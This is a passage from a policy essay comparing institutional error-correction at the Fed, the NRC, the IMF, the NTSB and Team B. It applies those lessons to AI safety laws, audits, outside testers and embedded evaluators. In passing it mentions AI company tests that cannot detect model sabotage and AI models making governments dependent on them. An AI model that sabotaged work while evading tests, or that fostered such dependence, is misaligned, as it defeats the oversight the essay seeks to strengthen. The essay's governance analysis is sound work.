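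The laws differ in how easily the state can correct their definitions of the danger. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers. This requirement does not include "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", the terms that contain the theory of the danger. New York's yearly report may recommend changes to any part of its law.

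A second, lighter category of report would help more than a shorter deadline. Each month, companies could briefly report any events that none of their published threat models had predicted, along with the number of agent sessions they ran. These reports would carry no fine. The false tip to the police would have belonged in this category.

### Reviews on a fixed date

Some doctrines last because they are awkward for any official to attack, as the real bills doctrine was in 1930. A review held on a fixed date puts the doctrine on the agenda, so no official has to make an enemy by raising it.

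The Fed now reviews its policy framework in public about every five years, though Powell (2025) says in *Monetary Policy and the Fed’s Framework Review* that there is "nothing magic about a five-year pace." For the second review, he explains, officials held public meetings around the country and a research conference, and then debated staff papers at a series of policy meetings.

The first review, in 2019–20, responded to the failed forecasts of 2015. Interest rates had stayed near zero for seven years after the financial crisis, and inflation had remained below target. In August 2020 the Fed therefore made two changes. It would aim for inflation that averaged 2 percent, so after a period below 2 percent it would aim for inflation "moderately above" 2 percent for a time. It would also respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum, rather than to "deviations" in either direction,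 as in its earlier statement.

Both changes favored higher inflation. Suppose inflation runs at 1.5 percent for two years. Under the new rule the Fed might aim for 2.5 percent over the next two, for an average of 2. But if inflation runs at 2.5 percent for two years, the Fed aims only to return to 2, and the average is 2.25. Over many such episodes, inflation would average more than the target. The employment rule counted only a shortfall as an error. Because policy takes time to affect the economy, the Fed has to act before it knows where employment will end up, and under such a rule it will lean towards too much stimulus. Eggertsson and Kohn call the result an inflationary bias, and note that the Fed accepted it deliberately to offset the opposite bias, which arose because interest rates could not fall much below zero.

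The next month the Fed went further and said it would keep rates near zero until inflation had passed the target and employment had reached its maximum. Taken literally, this allowed any level of inflation as long as employment was below its maximum. The commitment had an escape clause, but the Fed never used it. Inflation began rising sharply in March 2021, and the Fed did not raise rates until March 2022.

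*Rethinking the Fed's Framework* (2025), from the free-market research institute AIER, makes the harshest criticism. It argues that officials kept treating inflation as temporary throughout 2021 "even as evidence to the contrary mounted", and that the new framework contributed. This comes close to accusing the Fed of lock-in. Christina Romer, who has also written on the Fed of the 1930s, said at a 2024 panel quoted in Brookings' *The Fed does listen* that the framework "almost didn't recognize" that very high inflation could happen. Eggertsson and Kohn are more measured, and think an earlier response would probably have lowered inflation somewhat but would not have prevented the surge, which also surprised most economists outside the Fed.

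Lipińska and colleagues found that professional forecasters and other central banks made errors similar to the Fed's without having adopted its new framework. They also estimate that keeping inflation near target would have required serious damage to jobs and output. The framework was therefore probably a minor cause of the inflation and a larger cause of the delay. Even that delay was short by the standards of the 1930s. Once officials accepted that they were wrong, they raised rates by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months, without waiting for the next review.

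In August 2025 the second review removed both changes. The Fed went back to a plain 2 percent target and dropped the word "shortfalls", largely as its critics had asked. But Employ America (2025), an advocacy group for full employment, had urged the Fed to keep "shortfalls", which it credited with helping the rapid recovery from the 2020 recession.

Powell's reasons for the changes are less satisfying than the changes themselves. He said that the idea of a moderate overshoot had "proved irrelevant", because the inflation that arrived was neither moderate nor intended. He said the Fed removed "shortfalls" because of "communications challenges", since people had not always read the word as the Fed meant it. The Fed still held the view behind the word, he said. In the speech, he hardly addressed the charge that the framework had delayed the Fed's response. The Fed had also ruled out any change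 to the 2 percent target before the review began, and Brookings notes that the Fed published no lessons from its use of bond purchases and advance promises about interest rates during the pandemic.

An institution that reviews itself can evidently change its doctrine in the direction its critics want, but it finds it much harder to say that the doctrine did harm. The first review is more worrying because it was open, careful and well staffed, yet it produced a framework designed for the previous decade's problem seven months before the opposite problem arrived. Officials had asked how to avoid repeating their last mistake, but they seem to have spent much less time on how the new doctrine could fail.

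Inflation was still about 3.6 percent in August 2026, and Warsh told reporters that by October it had been above the Fed's target for close to six years. He had started another review in June, ten months after the last one ended. According to The Standard's *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review*, people from outside the Fed lead this review, including Thomas Sargent. His work on self-confirming beliefs is directly relevant to the Fed's problem.

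AI companies have adopted scheduled review more fully than any other safeguard. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Companies have been revising their frameworks more often than that. But under both laws each company reviews itself and updates its framework "as appropriate", and a company that changes nothing does not have to explain why.

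A yearly review is also slow for AI, but a failed prediction could trigger one early. If the Fed had written in 2020 that it would reopen its framework after six months of inflation above 3 percent, the review would probably have begun by the end of 2021, well over three years before it dropped the language. An AI institute that had published the sample entry would reopen its threat model as soon as it counted the seventh break-in, even if the next scheduled review was eleven months away.

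## Safeguards that give critics and outsiders weight

An AI company that reviews its own framework relies mostly on people who accept it. Critics inside the company and people outside it are more likely to ask whether the framework covers the right danger, but they need some way to make the company listen. Nuclear regulators, the International Monetary Fund and American aviation have all tried to give critics or outsiders this kind of influence.

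### A small leak at Three Mile Island

In the 1970s, American nuclear regulators focused on the sudden break of a large pipe carrying cooling water to a reactor. They reasoned that a plant able to survive the worst break could survive any smaller one. This threat model seemed cautious, but the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a large government project, had found that small leaks were much more likely than large breaks and contributed more to the risk of a meltdown.

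On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure and failed to close. A light on the control panel went out when the plant sent the valve a signal to shut, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Because another gauge showed a high water level, the operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

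President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of twelve people, mostly from outside the nuclear industry, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. Its report that October, *The Need for Change*, traced the confusion partly to the regulators' preoccupation with large breaks. A large break develops so fast that equipment has to respond automatically. In a small leak, the outcome can depend on what people do over several hours, and nobody had prepared the operators for that. The commission also said that, after years without harm to the public, "the belief that nuclear power plants are sufficiently safe grew into a conviction".

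A few insiders had seen the problem earlier. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and came to no harm. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned that the mistake could be disastrous at full power, but the company sent operators no new instructions before the accident at Three Mile Island. James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), spent months raising the Ohio incident within the agency. He reached two of its commissioners about a week before the accident.

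### The NRC's dissent procedure

In 1980 the NRC wrote down a formal procedure for staff who disagree with the agency. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) describes how it worked two decades later. An employee could file a written objection to a decision, a policy or an established practice. Managers chose the chair and one other member of a three-person panel, and the chair picked the third from a list the employee proposed. The panel made a recommendation, and the head of the office decided. A dissenter could therefore challenge the agency's theory of the danger as well as point out departures from its rules.

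Few people use the procedure. A review panel at the NRC (2002) counted 47 cases since 1994, and the NRC (2014) counted 28 in the decade from 2004, in an agency that makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. The agency sometimes changed its position as a result, though these counts don't show how often. The 2002 panel recommended awards for two dissenters whose dissents had improved regulatory decisions. The agency accepted nine cases between May 2004 and the end of 2005. It had closed two by then, and both led to improvements (NRC 2006). In one, about mock attacks on nuclear plants, inspectors had focused on whether the guards successfully defended their targets, and the agency agreed to add other measures of performance. In the other, the panel that reviewed it thought the staff had been right about the pipes but still recommended changes to the agency's method of ranking safety problems.

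Dissenters' views of the process are mixed. The auditors interviewed 27 people in 2000, and only nine believed that the agency had directly addressed their concern. One case had been open for about nine years. In another, the dissenter said that a panel member had to check calculations the member had originally done himself. The answers were much better by 2014, when seven of nine dissenters said the process had added value to the final decision. But the NRC sent that survey only to the 12 dissenters who still worked there. That excluded anyone who had left, and a former employee had told the auditors in 2000 that he would still be at the agency if he had never filed.

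Fear also keeps some people from using it. In 2014, 18 percent of NRC staff worried that filing could affect their careers, and another 46 percent were unsure. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, reported that only 64 percent of employees surveyed in 2015 thought people could tell the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, but the figures came from the NRC's own study.

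*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 complaints about the procedure and a related one for draft documents. Dissenters mostly doubted that the procedures worked, while the managers who ruled on their cases mostly thought the procedures took too much time. Both groups largely agreed that the NRC would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. This treats employees decently, but an agency that keeps a dissent procedure for this reason has little cause to check whether the procedure catches mistakes.

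The managers have since got much of what they wanted. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March the NRC cut its target for deciding a formal dissent from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. The agency now uses a screening tool to rank cases by their importance to safety, and puts more work into those that rank high. Mike King, the NRC's executive director, said the changes would not make reviews less thorough.

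Speed is welcome after nine-year delays, but someone who thinks the agency has misjudged the danger will also disagree with how it ranks dangers. In 1978, a tool built on the regulators' theory would probably have ranked a stuck relief valve far below a broken main pipe. Suppose ten dissents arrive each year, and one in a hundred is right that the agency's whole theory is wrong. Suppose also that the tool sends only 10 percent of those correct challenges for a full review, but 90 percent of other important cases. The agency would then receive a correct challenge to its theory about once a decade and fully review one about once a century. Meanwhile, its managers would see a tool that worked nine times out of ten. They could reduce the problem by asking someone outside the agency to rank any dissent that disputes the ranking.

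### Sincere and appointed dissenters

A manager who hears no dissent can appoint someone to supply it. In 1587, the Catholic Church began appointing a "devil's advocate" to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether an appointed critic helps as much as a sincere one, and described two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

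In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much to award an injured person for pain and suffering. Everyone favoured less than $150,000. The messages each participant saw from the other three were scripted. In some groups, all three agreed with the participant. In others, one of them argued for a high award, either as a personal opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with identical arguments in both cases.

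Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more reasons for the view they already held.

The second experiment tested whether a devil's advocate would be more effective if people knew she believed what she was arguing. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member, an accomplice of the researchers, typed the same scripted objections every time. Participants proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, only when she presented the objections as her own. If the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, knowing she agreed with the objections made no difference.

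Even the "sincere" dissenters were following a script, so these experiments show how people respond when they believe a critic is sincere. The experiments also measured the thoughts and solutions people produced, but more solutions do not guarantee a better decision.

Other research mostly points the same way. Groups often look for information that supports the option they already prefer. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, found that including someone who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. But a devil's advocate may help where real disagreement already exists. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey found in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) that groups became less inclined to stick with a losing investment when they had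 both a real difference of opinion and an appointed devil's advocate.

An AI company that assigns employees to argue that its threat model is wrong should therefore expect less from them than from a colleague who believes the model is wrong. But sincerity does not guarantee influence, as Carl Snyder's two years of argument at the New York Fed showed.

### The IMF's evaluation office

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn its member countries of trouble. In 2001 it set up an Independent Evaluation Office, which works separately from the Fund's management and staff. The office's director decides what to investigate.

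The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) covers 2004 to 2007, when banks in the United States and Europe were taking the risks that led to the financial crisis. The Fund feared that large trade and borrowing imbalances between countries would cause a sudden fall in the dollar and a global recession, and it repeatedly warned about this. It gave few clear warnings about the banks, and its main message was still optimistic in April 2007. After the Asian crisis of the 1990s, it had started a regular exercise to identify vulnerable countries. The Fund left out the advanced economies, although some members of its board wanted them included.

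The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the Fund's staff had ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth, debt and household finances, so a shortage of data was not the main problem. In April 2008 they estimated the financial sector's losses without any new data. The Fed had similarly neglected its own bank data in 1931.

Most of the staff were macroeconomists, and many thought finance was a side issue. The Fund's chief economist, Olivier Blanchard, admitted in 2009 that he had thought so too until recently. Some of the risks appeared, in general terms, in one of the Fund's publications on financial stability. But in a later survey, almost half the respondents in the departments that monitor individual countries said they seldom or never used the publication. Several senior staff also felt that expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career".

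IMF staff accepted the office's recommendations but complained that it had quoted selectively (IMF 2011). They also thought it should have put more emphasis on national supervisors' refusal to share data about important banks. The office had found that the teams monitoring advanced economies usually received the information they requested. It doubted that these teams would have known what to do with more, given how they thought about finance. The office is probably right, since the staff had made little use of the data they already had.

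So the office was free to question the Fund's theory of the danger, and did so bluntly. But it published its findings in January 2011, more than three years after the crisis began. Its rules forbid it to interfere with the Fund's current operations, which makes an early warning difficult. Many of the weaknesses it described had been on record for over a decade. Earlier evaluations had repeatedly recommended that the Fund study how financial trouble spreads to the rest of the economy, but the Fund had done too little in response.

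The Fund changed a good deal after the crisis. It made regular stability assessments compulsory for 29 countries and territories with large financial sectors, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Financial Surveillance* (2019). The office judged the improvement substantial but noted that no major crisis had yet tested it. It is hard to tell how much the 2011 evaluation contributed, because the worst financial crisis since the 1930s would have pushed the Fund to change anyway.

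*Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024) notes that earlier outside reviews of the office repeatedly found that the IMF did too little to carry out the office's recommendations. It also advises the office to begin some evaluations earlier, while the IMF can still correct its course. Recent figures suggest that follow-up is improving, as the IMF completed 49 of 91 outstanding actions in a year, compared with 24 the year before (IMF, 2024).

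### Investigators who do not regulate

An agency that writes safety rules and also investigates accidents may have to find fault with its own work. In 1974 Congress removed this conflict in transport by making the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) fully independent of the agencies that regulate airlines, railways and ships. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and the most serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It determines the probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot make rules. The Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any rejection.

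The investigation of TWA Flight 800 shows what this independence makes possible. The Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, had long relied on keeping sparks and other sources of ignition out of fuel tanks. Five months after the crash, the NTSB asked it to make the vapour inside the tanks less flammable as well. In its final report in 2000, the NTSB listed among the contributing factors the idea that designers could prevent explosions solely by eliminating sources of ignition. The FAA had certified planes on the basis of that idea, so the NTSB was criticising the regulator's theory of the danger. An inspector who checked the plane against the FAA's rules might have found nothing wrong with it.

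The FAA did not require airlines to make their fuel tanks less flammable until July 2008, twelve years after the crash. An FAA advisory committee concluded in 2001 that filling tanks with inert gas would cost more than it was worth, and engineers later found a cheaper method. Regulators have to consider costs, and they should be able to refuse a recommendation. Because the NTSB does not have to defend the rules or pay for new ones, it could keep arguing for the change throughout those years.

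The Kemeny Commission was similarly independent, but it disbanded after delivering its report. A permanent investigator can track its recommendations for decades and return to an old case when a new accident casts doubt on its conclusions. For example, the NTSB at first could not determine why a Boeing 737 crashed in Colorado in 1991. After investigating another crash and a near-disaster, it concluded in 2001 that the rudder had probably moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command.

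The AI field appears to have no investigator of this kind. Anthropic led the inquiries into its own 2026 incidents and, to its credit, corrected its first explanation. Another company might have kept its first explanation, and the public would have had little way to find out.

### Team B

Outsiders can also replace one mistaken theory with another. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the Central Intelligence Agency, allowed panels of outside experts to reassess the evidence on Soviet military power. The exercise became known as Team B, with the agency's own analysts as Team A. The most influential panel, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied what Soviet leaders wanted. The organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agency did.

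The panel made at least one fair criticism, which was that the agency's analysts counted weapons carefully but assumed too readily that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. However, the panel's own estimates were often worse. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number.

The panel's reasoning about submarines was even worse. Americans had found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a way to detect submarines without using sound. The panel found this hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already be operating one. If analysts can treat a lack of evidence for a system as a sign that it exists, no observation can count against their theory. Liquidationists had explained each worsening of the slump in much the same way.

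The Senate's intelligence committee reviewed the Team B exercise in 1978 and criticised it for drawing members from only one part of the range of opinion. Recruiting people who reject an institution's theory is a natural way to challenge it, and the case for rival gauges supports doing so. Team B was dangerous because officials gave one rival group great prominence without first agreeing how to judge its claims. Its bomber forecast at least included a number and a date, so anyone could check it eight years later. A body that brings in critics should ask them for predictions of that kind, and preferably choose critics who disagree with one another.

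### Outsiders in AI safety

Outside critics of AI companies had some of these powers in late 2026, and lawmakers were considering others:

| Device | Status | Can its user question the threat model? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection under California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, if the flaw could lead to a catastrophe as the law defines it |
| Annual independent audits in Illinois | From 2028 | Not if auditors only check compliance |
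| Outside testers such as METR | In use by invitation | Yes, as far as the company gives them access |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Proposed | That depends on the mandate Congress gives them |

SB 53 prohibits AI companies from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground lets employees report a danger even when the company has followed its own framework. For example, an employee who discovered that the company's tests could not detect sabotage could claim protection.

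Protection is much weaker for someone who disagrees with the law's theory of the danger. An employee might report that the company's models were slowly making a government dependent on them, which is close to what Jan Kulveit and his co-authors fear. The report might not qualify for protection, because no single incident would meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. The law also covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed something odd would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

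Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give employees who report a concern monthly updates on the investigation. At the NRC, by contrast, a panel reviews the dissent, the dissenter receives a decision with reasons, and the agency publishes a summary. An AI company could offer its staff the same process without a change in the law. It would need to let someone other than the framework's writers choose most of the panel, because NRC dissenters complained that managers picked two of the three members.

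The Illinois audits will be the first that any American state requires of large AI developers. Auditors normally compare what a company does with a written standard, and under laws of this type each company writes its own safety framework. A company that tested carefully for the wrong danger could therefore pass its audit every year. In 1978, an auditor could similarly have confirmed that a nuclear plant met every requirement for surviving a large pipe break. The audits would still help catch poor execution, such as a company skipping tests it had promised. Illinois could also ask each auditor to add a short section on serious harms that the framework leaves out.

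Outside testers already have some freedom to criticize AI companies publicly. METR, for example, published its disagreement with Anthropic about the automated research threshold. But METR needs a company's invitation and data, and a company that disliked a review could choose a friendlier tester next time. The IMF's evaluation office cannot lose its work this way, because the office's own director chooses its topics. An AI company could give a tester similar security through a multi-year contract that lets the tester choose its subjects and publish without the company's approval.

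In November, Dario Amodei proposed that legislation should place evaluators inside the leading AI companies. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would send in government evaluators. Evaluators who worked at a company every day could see internal models and experiments long before a release. They might also notice a danger that nobody had thought to report, if their mandate allowed them to look beyond the dangers the company had listed.

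The greater risk is that officials at an AI company would come to think like the company. The IMF's evaluators found that staff were uncomfortable challenging the authorities in rich countries, who had better data and many well-qualified economists, and suggested that this might be a case of "intellectual capture". The officials would likewise be surrounded by people who knew more about the models and had a ready answer to most questions.

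Evaluators at AI companies would probably need to stay at one company for several years and have their agency's support when the company complained. Moving them every year or so might keep them independent, but high turnover at the IMF left country teams constantly catching up, and staff felt uncomfortable raising difficult issues on their first visit. IMF staff also expected their own management to side with the country's government in a dispute.

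Congress could also copy the rule that requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer NTSB recommendations within 90 days. If evaluators thought an AI company had overlooked a danger, its management would have to reply in writing and give reasons for any refusal to act. The deadline would have to be much shorter than 90 days, since some companies release a new model in less time than that.
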